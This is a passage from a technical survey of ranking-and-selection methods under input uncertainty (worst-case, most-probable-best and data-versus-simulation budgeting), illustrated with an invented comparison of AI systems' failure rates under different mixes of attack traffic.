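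The allocation that minimises the sum for a large budget uses only k + m − 1 scenarios, namely all m scenarios of the best candidate and the worst scenario of each rival. For any pair of these, the exponent

gap² / [2(σ₁²/a₁ + σ₂²/a₂)]

measures how quickly the chance of confusing them falls as the budget grows, where a₁ and a₂ are their shares of the budget. Each scenario has one comparison that is hardest to get right. The rule sets the shares so that these hardest comparisons all have the same exponent, because runs that make an easy comparison even safer would do more good elsewhere.

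The developer doesn't know the true means, so the procedure begins with 20 runs of every scenario, calculates the shares from the estimated means, adds 20 more runs, and recalculates. In a test with five candidates and three distributions, Gao and colleagues used 2,260 runs and found the best candidate 99.6% of the time. Dividing the same number of runs equally succeeded 95.6% of the time, and an early fixed-confidence procedure by Fan and colleagues, which used about as many runs on average, succeeded 98.6% of the time. Equal allocation did worst in the test with ten candidates and ten distributions, where it succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 100% for Gao and colleagues' procedure and 99.1% for Fan and colleagues' procedure.

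Gao and colleagues' rule did less well in a later test with different means and only 10 initial runs per scenario. Wan, Hong and Fan (2023), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Procedure for Robust Selection of the Best*, compared it with a procedure that never stops testing any scenario for good. For each candidate, their procedure selects the distribution under which the mean could plausibly be highest. Among these scenarios, it runs the one whose mean could plausibly be lowest. Gao and colleagues' rule was ahead until the budget reached about 1,500 runs, but its success rate then levelled off near 80%, while the new procedure approached 100%. Gao and colleagues' rule had probably stopped testing some scenarios in which more runs would have corrected an early mistake.

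Wan, Li and Hong (2024), in *New Additive OCBA Procedures for Robust Ranking and Selection*, took the k + m − 2 comparisons that Fan and colleagues had used for fixed confidence and applied them to a fixed budget. Every comparison then involves the best candidate's worst scenario, so this scenario serves as a reference. The two-layer problem becomes an ordinary selection problem with k + m − 1 candidates, for which Chen and colleagues had published an allocation rule in 2000. Each scenario other than the reference receives runs in proportion to

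(σ / gap)²,

where the gap is the distance between its mean and that of the reference. The reference itself receives σ₁√(Σ n_r²/σ_r²) runs, with the sum taken over all the others. With 20 candidates and 20 distributions, the rule assigns runs to 39 of the 400 scenarios.

The procedure sometimes did worse than equal allocation when it gave each new batch of runs to the one scenario furthest below its target. Dividing each batch among the scenarios in proportion to their shortfalls fixed this. In an inventory problem with 143 restocking policies and nine demand distributions (1,287 scenarios), the corrected procedure found the best policy more often than either Gao and colleagues' rule or the 2023 procedure.

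The invented example shows a weakness of the additive rule. C's three scenarios have the same mean, so two of the gaps in the formula are zero. With estimated means, the gaps would be tiny instead, and the rule would use most of the budget to determine which of C's scenarios is worst, even though this doesn't affect the choice. Gao and colleagues' rule avoids this because it compares C's scenarios only with those of A and B.

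### The additive allocation algorithm

Wan and colleagues left open whether their procedure is consistent, and there was reason to doubt it. Ordinary selection procedures achieve consistency by testing every candidate again and again without end, and this one largely ignores most scenarios. Li, Wan and Hong (2025), in *Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection*, studied the question with a stripped-down algorithm called additive allocation:

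1. Run every scenario once.
2. Find each candidate's highest average. The candidate with the lowest of these is the current leader.
3. Run every scenario of the leader once more.
4. For each other candidate, run only the scenario that currently has its highest average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, and select the candidate that was the leader in the most rounds.

Each round takes k + m − 1 runs, or five in the invented example. Steps 3 and 4 correct opposite mistakes. Suppose early results make B look too good and C too bad, so B leads. Step 3 tests B under all three mixes, and B's average for a campaign rises towards 11%. Step 4 tests C in the scenario that looks worst for it, and C's average there falls towards 10%. After enough rounds, C takes the lead.

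Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm is consistent and that its probability of a wrong selection falls exponentially as the budget grows. Their upper bound on that probability is very loose. In the invented example, the bound falls below 5% only after almost 1.9 million runs, whereas the two-stage procedure can guarantee selecting C with about 460,000.

### How many scenarios a procedure must keep testing

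Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to any consistent procedure, however clever. As the budget grows, the procedure must go on testing all m scenarios of the best candidate and at least one scenario of every rival, which makes k + m − 1 in total. (The proof assumes normally distributed results and a single second-best candidate.)

The winner and the losers differ because one bad scenario is enough to disqualify a candidate. If the developer stopped testing C in ordinary traffic after a few runs, C could fail on 15% of inputs there and the developer would never find out. C can be the right choice only if all three of its means are low. The same is true of A, so a single scenario with a reliably high average rules it out. The proof compares two problems that differ only in the neglected scenarios and have different right answers. A procedure that tests those scenarios a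 limited number of times has some fixed chance of getting the same results in both problems, in which case it gives the same answer to both and is wrong on at least one.

Additive allocation reaches this minimum exactly. With probability one, it keeps testing k + m − 1 scenarios and eventually abandons all the others.

The scenario the algorithm keeps for a losing candidate need not be that candidate's worst. Suppose the developer adds a fourth mix, a smaller campaign in which multi-turn attacks make up 50% of inputs and direct requests 30%. A fails on 16.8% of inputs there, compared with 19.6% in the full campaign. If A has a lucky first run in the full campaign, the algorithm may start testing A in the smaller one and never return. This doesn't affect the selection, because 16.8% is well above C's worst mean of 10%. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm has a positive probability of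 settling on a scenario other than the worst whenever a losing candidate has a second scenario whose mean is higher than the winner's worst. Earlier work had treated finding every candidate's worst scenario, or at least estimating its mean accurately, as part of the task.

In their experiments, with ten candidates, five distributions and a million runs, 14 of the 50 scenarios received nearly all the runs, as the theory predicts. The fifth candidate's true worst case was the first distribution, but the algorithm concentrated that candidate's runs on the third in one trial and on the second in another. It still selected the right candidate both times. The probability of a wrong selection fell much faster than with equal allocation.

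Replacing the equal allocation in steps 3 and 4 with sampling rules from ordinary ranking and selection gave better results. A version based on top-two Thompson sampling, which divides its runs between the likely leader and a plausible challenger, was the most accurate in nearly every test. The tests included an inventory problem with 36 policies and a version of Fan and colleagues' queue. The consistency proof covers such versions only if they keep exploring enough, which a developer can ensure by occasionally choosing a scenario at random.

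Li and colleagues also found that giving all candidates the same random inputs under a given distribution improved accuracy, because it made the candidates easier to compare, but that giving one candidate the same inputs under all the distributions reduced accuracy. In the second case, a lucky draw can lower all of a weak candidate's averages together, so the weakness doesn't show in any scenario. For a developer testing AI systems, these results favour scoring all the systems on the same prompts within a mix and drawing new prompts for each mix. The two-stage calculation by category reuses prompts across mixes, but it is still valid because its guarantee holds whatever the correlation between a candidate's averages.

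### When the ambiguity set decides the winner

All these guarantees concern the best candidate over the given set of distributions. A critic can object that the developer largely chooses the winner by choosing the set. In the invented example, this is true even when the developer builds the set with a formal test. Against the unlucky log of 50 cases, the mix with heavier attacks has a chi-squared score of 4.0, and ordinary traffic has a score of 2.1. Both mixes pass at the 5% level, but the 15% level rejects scores above 3.79, so only ordinary traffic passes.

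| How the developer builds the set (invented example) | Mixes in the set | Candidate with the best worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Test at the 15% level | Ordinary traffic | A |
| Test at the 5% level | Ordinary traffic, heavier attacks | B |
| Test at the 5% level, plus a campaign added by judgement | All three | C |

The data are the same in every row, and more test runs would confirm each choice. Neither significance level is more correct, and 5% is a convention.

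Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes the set is given. They leave a fuller treatment to future work and offer their experiments as evidence that the approach works. The queue study is an easy test, because the true family, the lognormal, was never rejected and so was in the set in every repetition. The hospital study is a harder test, because its "true" distribution was the doctors' actual records, which match none of the six families exactly. The worst-case order still did best, but those families described the data reasonably well. Neither study shows what happens when the set omits something important, such as a new type of attack. The fixed-budget experiments can't show this either, because they count a selection as correct if it is best over the given set.

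The alternatives also depend on which distributions the analyst considers. Using only the best fit amounts to considering a set of one, and in the most variable version of the queue, an analyst who did this paid 31% more when the fitted distribution came from the wrong family. Averaging requires both a list of distributions and a weight for each. Worst-case selection is at least unaffected by how many similar distributions are on the list. In the invented example, adding ten slightly different versions of ordinary traffic would not change the worst-case choice, but with equal weights it would pull an average towards A.

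Worst-case selection is sensitive to a single extreme member of the set. In the invented example, anyone who argues for including the campaign is in effect arguing for C, and should have to explain why such a mix is plausible.

Adding distributions as a precaution also increases the number of test runs needed. If the largest variance stayed the same, going from 3 mixes to 100 would roughly double the runs per scenario in the two-stage procedure and raise the total about 70-fold. Additive allocation offsets only part of this increase, because it has to keep testing the winner under all 100 mixes. A developer who scores each category separately avoids most of the extra runs, since the same runs can be used for every mix.

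Fan and colleagues suggest checking a worst-case choice by also selecting under the best-fitting distribution, and by comparing the chosen candidate's mean under several distributions in the set. In the invented example, the first check would select A instead of C. The developer would then have to decide how seriously to take the campaign, and further test runs can't settle that because it is a question about attackers.

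## Selecting by average performance or by probability of being best

A developer who is willing to assign a probability to a campaign can use it to pick either the candidate with the lowest average failure rate, which is B in the invented example, or the candidate most likely to be the best, which is A. Each criterion needs a procedure for deciding which scenarios to run, and the two procedures allocate their runs very differently.

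### Averaging over the posterior

Chick (2001), in *Input distribution selection for simulation experiments*, studied the uncertainty about a simulation's mean output when the analyst is unsure of both the family and the parameters of the input distributions. *Bayesian model averaging* deals with this by giving each family a probability instead of choosing one. With several candidates it works like this:

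1. Draw a family, such as gamma or lognormal, according to the families' posterior probabilities.
2. Draw parameters for that family from their posterior.
3. Run every candidate under the resulting distribution.
4. Repeat many times, and pick the candidate with the best overall average.

*Accounting for Input Model and Parameter Uncertainty in Simulation* (Zouaoui and Wilson, 2001) takes a similar approach. The analyst first states how plausible each family of input distributions is, then computes an estimate of the average output and a confidence interval for it.

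The analyst has to decide how many runs to make under each draw. With R draws and r runs under each, the variance of a candidate's overall average is

V/R + σ²/(Rr),

where V is the variance of its mean between distributions and σ² is the noise of one run. For a fixed total of Rr runs, the second term doesn't change and the first is smallest when R is largest, so the analyst should make one run per draw. Suppose the developer in the invented example has 50,000 runs for A. Drawing a new mix for every run gives a standard error of 0.14 points, while drawing 100 mixes and making 500 runs under each gives 0.63.

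Selecting by average performance takes fewer runs than selecting by worst case because it leaves only one layer of selection. Each candidate's average is its failure rate under the average mix, so Bechhofer's formula applies unchanged. For 95% confidence and δ of two points, the formula requires about 1,720 runs per candidate, or 5,200 in total. The two-stage worst-case procedure required 115,500 for the same δ.

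### Choosing the next candidate and distribution

In *Bayesian Simulation Optimization with Input Uncertainty*, Pearce and Branke (2017) use the results of all earlier runs to choose the next candidate and distribution, rather than drawing distributions at random. Their method is meant for problems where designs and input parameters vary continuously. Their test problems allow only 100 runs, 10 initial ones and 90 chosen one at a time, so each run has to provide information about nearby designs and inputs too.

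They get this from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the mean for every pair of design and input, with a measure of uncertainty, and assumes that similar pairs have similar means. Averaging the predictions over a sample of inputs gives an estimate F̂(a) of the average performance of each design a. Before making a run, the analyst can also calculate how far it is likely to move these estimates. For a possible run at input x and design a, the new estimate for any design a′ will be

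F̂(a′) + Z · S(a′; x, a),

where Z is a standard normal variable and S measures how much that run would change the estimate for a′.

Pearce and Branke adapt two well-known rules for choosing the run. *Efficient global optimisation* picks the pair with the largest expected improvement of the tested design's new estimate over the current best estimate. It treats the current best estimate as fixed, although running one design also changes the predictions for similar ones. The *knowledge gradient* accounts for these changes by calculating the expected rise in the best estimate among all tested designs, including the new one. It takes more computing because every design's estimate may change.

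Likewise, a run of A under one of the three mixes changes A's average by that mix's probability times the change in A's estimated rate there. If A has had the same number of runs under each mix and the developer estimates its rate under each mix separately, the typical change is proportional to the mix's probability times the standard deviation of a single run's result. This product is 0.115 for ordinary traffic, 0.057 for heavier attacks and 0.119 for a campaign. A campaign is less likely than ordinary traffic, but A's results are noisier in a campaign, so a run in either is about equally informative.

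### Finding the most probable best

In *Selection of the Most Probable Best*, Kim, Kim and Song treat selection by probability of being best as two nested selection problems. The inner problem is to find the winner under each distribution. The outer problem is to find the candidate whose winning distributions have the highest total probability. They work with a fixed budget and try to minimise the probability of selecting the wrong candidate.

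An error in an inner problem may or may not matter for the outer one. In the invented example, there are six ways to get a single inner winner wrong:

| Inner mistake (invented example) | Preference probabilities of A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 20%, 30% | A |
| B ranked first in ordinary traffic | 0%, 70%, 30% | B |
| C ranked first in ordinary traffic | 0%, 20%, 80% | C |
| A ranked first under heavier attacks | 70%, 0%, 30% | A |
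| C ranked first under heavier attacks | 50%, 0%, 50% | Tie between A and C |
| A ranked first in a campaign | 80%, 20%, 0% | A |
| B ranked first in a campaign | 50%, 50%, 0% | Tie between A and B |

Mistakes in A's favour don't lead to a wrong selection. Kim, Kim and Song count a tie as a false selection, but if the developer settles ties in favour of A, the answer depends only on ordinary traffic. A is sure of its 50% only if it really does come first there. B is the close rival, 0.9 points behind A, while C is 4.4 points behind. About 3,800 runs each of A and B in ordinary traffic would rank those two correctly with 95% probability.

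### Balance weights

With many distributions, nobody can write out such a table. For k candidates and B distributions there are kᴮ possible patterns of inner winners, or 10⁵⁰ in one of the paper's test problems. Kim, Kim and Song replace the full list with a *balance weight* for each possible mistake. Let d_i be the lead of the most probable best over candidate i in preference probability, and let w_b be the probability of distribution F_b. The balance weight for wrongly ranking i first under F_b is

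- max(1, d_i / w_b), if the most probable best does not win under F_b;
- max(1, min(d_i/2, smallest d_j) / w_b), if it does, where the smallest d_j is its lead over the closest rival.

This weight is roughly the number of such mistakes it would take to overturn the result, so comparisons with low weights are important. The two cases differ because the mistake lowers the leader's total only if the leader won under F_b. If it didn't win, the mistake only adds w_b to candidate i's total. If it did, the mistake also subtracts w_b from the leader's total, so the leader's gap over i shrinks by 2w_b and its gap over every other rival shrinks by w_b.

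The main test problem has ten candidates and 50 equally likely distributions. The most probable best wins under nine distributions, the runner-up under six, and seven others under five each, while one candidate never wins. Mistaking the runner-up for the winner has a balance weight of 1.5 under distributions where the most probable best should have won and 3 under the others. For the candidate that never wins, the weights are 3 and 9, so the procedure can tolerate many more mistakes about it.

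For a large budget, the chance of confusing a candidate with the winner under F_b falls exponentially, at a rate G that depends on their gap, their noise and their shares of the runs, as in the fixed-budget rules for the worst case. The best allocation under this simplification meets three conditions:

1. The product of balance weight and G is the same for every mistake that involves a candidate other than the most probable best. Important comparisons therefore get a higher G, which usually means more runs.
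2. Under each distribution, the winner's squared number of runs, divided by its variance, equals the sum of the same quantity over the losers, leaving out the most probable best.
3. Where the most probable best loses, its share of the runs falls towards zero.

The last condition is unusual, since ordinary selection procedures give every candidate a fixed share of a large budget. It follows because mistakes in the leader's favour are harmless. In the invented example, A needs hardly any runs under heavier attacks or in a campaign. The worst-case criterion, by contrast, would reject A because of its result in a campaign.

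About 40% of the runs go to ordinary traffic, 8% to heavier attacks and 52% to a campaign. The campaign condition gets so many because B trails C by only one point there, and ranking B first would produce a tie.

The simplification can waste runs when there are few distributions. Suppose the probabilities are 52%, 19% and 29% instead. A now has more than half of the total, so mistakes outside ordinary traffic cannot move it out of first place. But B's balance weight in a campaign is still only about 1.1, because the formula allows fractions of a mistake and does not account for there being only one campaign to be wrong about. The rule would therefore use about 57% of the budget on the two mixes that cannot change the result. When the list is this short, the developer should check the possible mistakes directly.

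Kim, Kim and Song measured how much efficiency the simplification loses in their own problems by comparing the error's rate of decrease with an upper bound on the best possible rate. The rate fell short of the bound by an average of 2.3% in the main test problem. The average shortfall rose to 15.1% when they made the leader more dominant, so that it was best under 15 distributions and each of its closest rivals was best under five.

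### Why the plug-in algorithm falls short

The conditions involve the true means, which the analyst doesn't know. The simplest algorithm plugs in the current averages:

1. Run every scenario a few times.
2. Find the apparent winner under each distribution, add up the probabilities, and call the candidate with the highest total the leader.
3. Find the possible mistake with the smallest product of balance weight and G.
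4. Run either the candidate involved in that mistake or the apparent winner under that distribution, according to the second condition.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

This algorithm eventually finds the most probable best, but the third condition may keep its allocation from ever becoming optimal. Once the leader seems to lose under some distribution, the algorithm tends to stop running it there, even if a few unlucky runs caused the apparent loss.

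Kim, Kim and Song give an example with 50 equally likely distributions, in which the leader is truly best under 15 and the runner-up under 10. If early results show the leader best under 13 and the runner-up under 12, the algorithm already selects correctly and may never correct the two misassigned distributions. It then calculates the balance weights from a lead of one distribution instead of five, and allocates runs as though the leader and runner-up were much closer than they are.

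Their fix adds randomness under the evaluation distributions where the leader seems to lose. There, the algorithm replaces the leader's average with a value drawn from a normal distribution centred on that average, with a variance that shrinks as runs accumulate. If the drawn value beats the apparent winner, the algorithm provisionally counts that evaluation distribution as one the leader wins, and may run the leader there again.

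In the invented example, A trails B by 1.1 points under heavier attacks. If the averages equal the true means, then after 100 runs of A under those attacks, A's drawn value beats B's average about 35% of the time. After 10,000 runs, it does so about once in 20,000 draws. The algorithm therefore keeps checking early results that could be wrong, and almost stops checking once there is little doubt.

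With this change, the algorithm runs every scenario infinitely often, and its allocation satisfies the three conditions in the limit. Kim, Kim and Song do not prove that its probability of error falls at the corresponding rate. Proving this is an open problem for such algorithms even in ordinary ranking and selection. Their theory also assumes independent runs, so it does not cover scoring all the systems on the same prompts.

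Two further versions are for an analyst who wants to report the preference probability itself. One is designed to identify exactly the distributions under which the leader wins, and the other only to avoid missing any of them. Both must keep giving the leader a fixed share of the runs under distributions where it loses, because counting one of those as a win would now make the reported probability too high.

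### Sharing results between similar distributions

Early averages are unreliable, and a bad one can misdirect many later runs. If a candidate's mean changes smoothly with the input parameter, its results under one distribution also help estimate its mean under similar ones. *Kernel ridge regression* replaces each average with a combination of all the candidate's averages, giving more weight to those from similar distributions and those based on more runs. As runs accumulate, each estimate approaches the average it replaced, so the limiting allocation stays the same. With the settings in the paper's experiments, the estimates equal the predictions of a Gaussian process like the one that Pearce and Branke use.

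A developer who keeps results separate by category has less need for this method. It is more useful when the distributions differ in something continuous, such as conversation length, and nobody knows the exact form of the relationship.

### Benchmarks and a market simulation

On the main test problem, Kim, Kim and Song used 10,000 repetitions to compare their algorithms with equal allocation and with a rule for *contextual* ranking and selection, which tries to find the right winner under every distribution. The version with random draws reduced the error fastest, and its advantage over both competitors grew with the budget. The simple plug-in version also beat both on this problem, but it lost to the contextual rule when the leader was more dominant, because it then underestimated the leader's total more severely. Doubling the noise or skewing its distribution made every method less accurate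 but didn't change the main pattern.

Their second experiment models a firm choosing one of seven products to launch. Customers' sensitivity to price may change by the launch date, so the firm assigns probabilities to 20 possible values. (They note that General Motors decides the features of its vehicles four years ahead.) Each run simulates the purchases of 100 customers, who can also buy from competing firms or buy nothing. The best product is the one that gives the firm the largest share of total spending.

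| Product | Price | Probability of being best | Average market share | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 18.9% | 21.4% | 5,508 |
| 2 | 350 | 0% | 23.7% | 5,665 |
| 3 | 210 | 44.0% | 24.3% | 5,095 |
| 4 | 420 | 14.0% | 23.2% | 5,802 |
| 5 | 350 | 0% | 22.3% | 5,312 |
| 6 | 400 | 0% | 20.1% | 4,905 |
| 7 | 300 | 23.1% | 24.7% | 5,717 |

Product 3, the cheapest, is the most probable best. In 100,000 repetitions, the version with kernel ridge regression found it far more reliably than any other method with the same budget.

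The experiment also shows that some inner problems matter little. At the sixth value of price sensitivity, the estimated market shares of Products 1 and 4 are 24.471% and 24.467%, a difference smaller than the simulation's margin of error. A procedure that had to identify the right winner at every value could need an enormous number of runs to separate this pair, even though Product 3 has the highest total whichever of them wins.

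### What a preference probability leaves out

Product 3's average revenue is the second lowest of the seven products and 11% below Product 7's. Its average market share is also slightly lower than Product 7's. When customers care least about price, Product 3's share is 15.9%, 11.4 points below Product 1's 27.3%. Product 2 is never the best, so its preference probability is zero, but it is never more than 6.4 points behind the best product, the smallest maximum regret of the seven.

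Kim, Kim and Song defend their criterion by pointing out that an average market share is hard to interpret when the size of the market changes. In their simulation, about 15% of customers buy nothing at the lowest price sensitivity, and roughly half buy nothing at the highest. Their objection to averaging shares is fair, but it doesn't apply to revenue. They also interpret a low preference probability as a high chance of failing to become the market leader, but the calculation compares the firm's seven products only with one another, so it cannot show whether any of them would outsell competitors' products.

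Since the criterion counts narrow and large wins equally, a developer also needs to know the expected loss from each choice. In the invented example, choosing A causes an average of 3.1 more failures per hundred inputs than choosing the best candidate for each mix. The figure is 0.75 for B and 2.7 for C.

The probabilities can also be inaccurate. The algorithms need a finite list of distributions, so an analyst with a continuous posterior has to sample from it, and more test runs can't correct an unrepresentative sample. With the unlucky log of 50 cases and the prior based on an earlier product, A had a 51% chance of being best. A sample of 50 mixes from that posterior would fail to put A ahead about half the time, even if the developer knew every failure rate exactly.

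A distribution with zero probability affects neither criterion, however badly a candidate would do under it. If the developer leaves out the campaign, where A would do worst of the candidates, the probabilities of the other two mixes rise to 71% and 29%. The developer then becomes more confident in A, because its preference probability rises from 50% to 71%. A also takes the lead on average, with a failure rate of 6.5% against 6.8% for B.

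## Dividing effort between deployment data and test runs

Deployment data and test runs both take money or time, so a developer who can still get more of both has to decide how to divide effort between them.

In the invented example, suppose the true shares are 70% direct requests, 20% templates and 10% multi-turn attacks, and the choice is between A and B. The developer logs N cases, then draws test prompts at random from the estimated mix, separately for each candidate. The variance of the estimated gap, in squared percentage points, is approximately

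31.9/N + 529/M_A + 608/M_B,

where M_A and M_B are the numbers of runs. A run has a much larger variance than a logged case because it gives only a pass or a failure. For a 95% chance of choosing A, the total must be no more than 0.30. The cheapest way to achieve this depends on the cost of collecting and labelling a case.

| Cost of a logged case, in test runs (invented example) | Logged cases | Runs of A and B together | Share of the budget spent on cases |
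|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,005 | 8,500 | 11% |
| 10 | 390 | 10,400 | 27% |
| 100 | 196 | 16,600 | 54% |

As cases become more expensive, the developer should log fewer of them and add runs to compensate. But every plan needs at least 107 cases, because at that point the first term alone reaches 0.30.

### One budget for both

Wu and Zhou derive a general rule for a fixed budget. Let c_D be the cost of one observation and c_S the cost of one run. For each rival i of the best candidate, let M_i be its number of runs, σᵢ² the variance of one run, and ψᵢ² the variance that one observation contributes to the gap between i and the best. The number of observations should then be about

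N = √[ (c_S/c_D) Σ ψᵢ² Mᵢ²/σᵢ² ].

If data become four times as expensive relative to runs, the rule halves the number of observations per run. If a change in the inputs would affect all candidates equally, every ψᵢ is zero and the rule allocates no effort to collecting data, because their order can't change.

Wu and Zhou's procedure begins with a small sample of data and some runs of every candidate, from which the analyst estimates the quantities in the formula. The analyst then collects the rest of the data and uses the remaining budget for runs, following an ordinary fixed-budget rule. If the final estimate of the inputs is still in the perturbation region, where the wrong candidate leads, those runs will not help. They prove that the probability of a wrong selection still falls exponentially as the budget grows, provided that the initial samples grow in proportion to it.

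Wu and Zhou tested the procedure on a factory choosing among 20 target stock levels. Monthly demand averages 1 unit, and the best level is 5, but it would be 4 if demand averaged 0.9 and 6 if it averaged 1.1. Each observation of demand used as much of the budget as either 2 or 10 simulation runs, and the total budget was 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000. They tried allocating from 10% to 90% of the budget to data, in steps of 10%, and found that the share given by their formula was close to the best in each case. That comparison used the true means and sensitivities. When the analyst had to estimate these values, accuracy was lower for small budgets, but the difference soon disappeared as the budget grew.

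### Testing while data arrive

Sometimes the developer can't control how fast data arrive and wants to choose as soon as the evidence is good enough. Wu and Zhou's second setting divides time into stages. In each stage, a new batch of data arrives, and the analyst updates the estimate of the input distribution and does a new batch of runs for every candidate under the updated estimate.

The old runs are a problem because the analyst made them under less accurate estimates. Discarding them all would leave too few runs to average, while keeping them all would retain the early errors. Wu and Zhou discard the oldest fraction η and average the rest. After n stages, the variance of the estimated gap between two candidates is approximately

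[w V_input + V_run/(1 − η)] / n, where w = 2/(1 − η) + 2η log η/(1 − η)².

V_input is the variance due to one stage's data and V_run the variance due to one stage's runs.

| Fraction of runs discarded, η | Multiplier on input variance, w | Multiplier on run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 2.00 |

If nothing is discarded, the input variance doubles because the average gives the early observations too much weight. The first observations enter every later estimate, while the last ones enter only a few.

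How much to discard depends on which kind of error is larger. If the developer in the invented example makes 100 runs of A and of B for each logged case, discarding about a third of the runs reduces the variance by 20%. With one run of each per case, sampling noise is the larger error, and the developer should keep almost all the runs. A developer who scores each category separately doesn't face this trade-off, because old runs stay valid when the estimated shares change.

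Wu and Zhou widen the usual boundary for eliminating a candidate. They eliminate a candidate when another leads it by more than the sum of two margins, one for sampling noise and one for input uncertainty. The second margin depends on how noisy the data are and how quickly the gap between the two candidates can change with the input parameters. Both margins shrink roughly as √(log n / n), so eventually only one candidate remains, and the procedure guarantees that it is the best with the promised probability.

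Wu and Zhou tested three versions on the stock problem. The basic version calculates margins for each candidate separately, while the pairwise version calculates them for the difference between two candidates, which is usually less sensitive to the inputs. The third version is a heuristic that takes its margins from the variance formula above and has no guarantee. In each stage, the analyst received a batch of new observations for each demand distribution and ran each candidate the same number of times.

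| Average number of stages needed | Batches of 100 | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One demand distribution** | | | |
| Basic | at least 10,000 | at least 5,000 | 606 |
| Pairwise | 3,451 | 302 | 19 |
| Heuristic | 593 | 49 | 3 |
| **A different one for each quarter** | | | |
| Basic | at least 10,000 | 3,384 | 161 |
| Pairwise | 4,279 | 335 | 20 |
| Heuristic | 156 | 11 | 1 |

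All three versions picked the best candidate almost every time. A standard elimination procedure that ignored input uncertainty did so only about 86% of the time with batches of 100, although its target was 95%. But the guarantee requires a lot of data. With one demand distribution and batches of 1,000, the pairwise version used about 302,000 observations of demand and the heuristic about 49,000. Success rates near 100% also mean that the procedures kept collecting data long after they had enough for 95%.

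*Data-Driven Ranking and Selection Under Input Uncertainty* (Wu, Wang and Zhou, 2022) extends the method to batches of varying size. Its margin for input uncertainty treats the error in a run as inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations available at the time. A run made with 25 logged cases is therefore assigned twice the error of one made with 100, which is a reason not to make many runs early.

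Wu and colleagues also let the analyst stop at any stage. The remaining candidates include the true best with at least the promised probability, and the one with the highest average is within a known margin of the best. A developer with a fixed release date may find this more useful than a guarantee that the procedure will eventually finish.

### Separate budgets at the same time

A single budget makes sense if money can buy either data or computing, but often the two are not interchangeable. The people who label conversations can't run more tests, and computers stand idle if the developer waits for all the labels before testing. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Ranking and Selection with Simultaneous Input Data Collection*, give the example of the retailer Alibaba, whose inventory simulations need both delivery times, which arrive daily, and data on consumer behaviour, which specialists collect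 through surveys.

Their procedure gives each resource its own budget and spends all the budgets in every stage. It divides the data budgets first, on the assumption that data cost far more than runs. The aim is to make the estimated inputs "acceptable", meaning that the true best candidate is still the best under them. For a large sample, the chance of failing at this falls exponentially at a rate set by the rival with the smallest value of

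gap² / (2 × input variance of the gap).

When a budget covers several sources of data, the analyst spends more on the sources that do most to distinguish the best candidate from the rival that is hardest to tell apart from it.

The procedure then assigns test runs one at a time. It first checks whether the current leader has enough runs compared with its rivals as a group. If so, the next run goes to the rival with the smallest value of

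gap² / (2 × input variance + noise of the rival's average + noise of the leader's average).

The 2 appears because Wang and Zhou keep every old run. If the gap between a rival and the leader is sensitive to the inputs, the rival gets more runs than it otherwise would, to offset an error that more runs can't reduce.

Wang and Zhou prove that the procedure finds the best candidate as the number of stages grows. They report that in both of their test problems it outperformed all the competing methods, including an earlier one that collects all its data before starting the runs.

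### The value of one more observation

In 2022, Ungredda, Pearce and Branke published a method for deciding whether to collect another observation or do another run. It combines a posterior over the input parameters with a Gaussian process, the model that Pearce and Branke had used to predict a candidate's performance at untried inputs. The method uses these to estimate each option's value of information, which is how much that option is expected to improve the final choice. Song and Kim (2025), in *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection*, note that these values have no exact formula, so the method has to estimate them by simulation before every decision.

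This kind of calculation can mislead if it covers only the next observation. After the unlucky log of 50 cases, with a flat prior, B's average is 0.43 points better than A's. No single new case could reverse that, so one more case appears worthless if the developer already knows the failure rates. Putting A ahead would take at least eight more cases, even if all were direct requests. But another 50 cases have roughly a 30% chance of changing the choice, and would lower the expected failure rate by about 0.1 points.

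### How fast confidence grows

Song and Kim work out how quickly data can remove the doubt about which candidate is best. They pick the most probable best, as Kim, Kim and Song did, but the probabilities now come from a posterior that the analyst updates with new data. For a single source of data and known failure rates, their theorem concerns the posterior probability that the true best candidate is not the best. As the number of cases n grows, this probability falls roughly as e^(−nD), where

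D = min Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c).

Here p is the true mix, and the minimum is over all mixes q under which another candidate wins. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which measures how quickly data from p make q implausible, so the mix that is hardest to rule out determines the rate.

The theorem assumes that the cases are independent draws from p and that the prior doesn't rule out any mix in the permitted range. It also requires the divergence to vary continuously, so in the invented example every share must stay above some small minimum, such as 1%. Otherwise q could give a category zero probability, which would make the divergence infinite.

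B is the first candidate to overtake A. Its failure rate minus A's is g = +3 points for direct requests, +2 for templates and −16 for multi-turn attacks, and the nearest mix that unseats A lies where the average of these is zero. Minimising the divergence under that condition gives

q_c = p_c / (1 + λg_c), with λ ≈ 0.0202.

The resulting shares are about 0.660, 0.192 and 0.148. A shift of four or five percentage points of traffic into multi-turn attacks, where A is weakest, accounts for most of the change. The divergence is about 0.0101 per logged case.

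Setting e^(−0.0101n) equal to 5% suggests that the developer needs about 300 cases for 95% confidence in A. The normal approximation above gave a minimum of only 107.

| Calculation (invented example) | Logged cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Song and Kim's exponent alone | 298 |
| Exponent of the normal approximation alone | 236 |
| Posterior with a flat prior, if the log matches the true shares | about 150 |
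| Full normal approximation | 107 |

The main reason for the difference is that an exponent gives only the long-run rate of decrease. The probability is the exponential multiplied by another factor, which is well below 1 and changes slowly. With 107 cases, for example, e^(−0.0101n) is 0.34, while the normal approximation gives a probability of 0.05. The factor has a large effect when the developer's target is a 5% chance of error, and very little when it is one in a billion.

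The normal approximation also has a different exponent, 0.9²/(2 × 31.9), or 0.0127, because it treats the uncertainty about the shares as symmetric. A log with 10% multi-turn attacks is more compatible with a true share of 15% than a symmetric curve implies, so the doubt about A shrinks more slowly than the approximation predicts. The flat prior adds a few more cases to the requirement because it counts one imaginary case in each category, which exaggerates the share of the rarest one.

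150 is therefore a more sensible log size to plan for than 107 or 298, though an unlucky log would need to be larger. The exponent is more useful for comparing data sources. With several sources, Song and Kim multiply each source's divergence by its share of the budget, divide by the cost of an observation, and add up the results. They then choose the shares that maximize the smallest total over all parameter values that change the winner.

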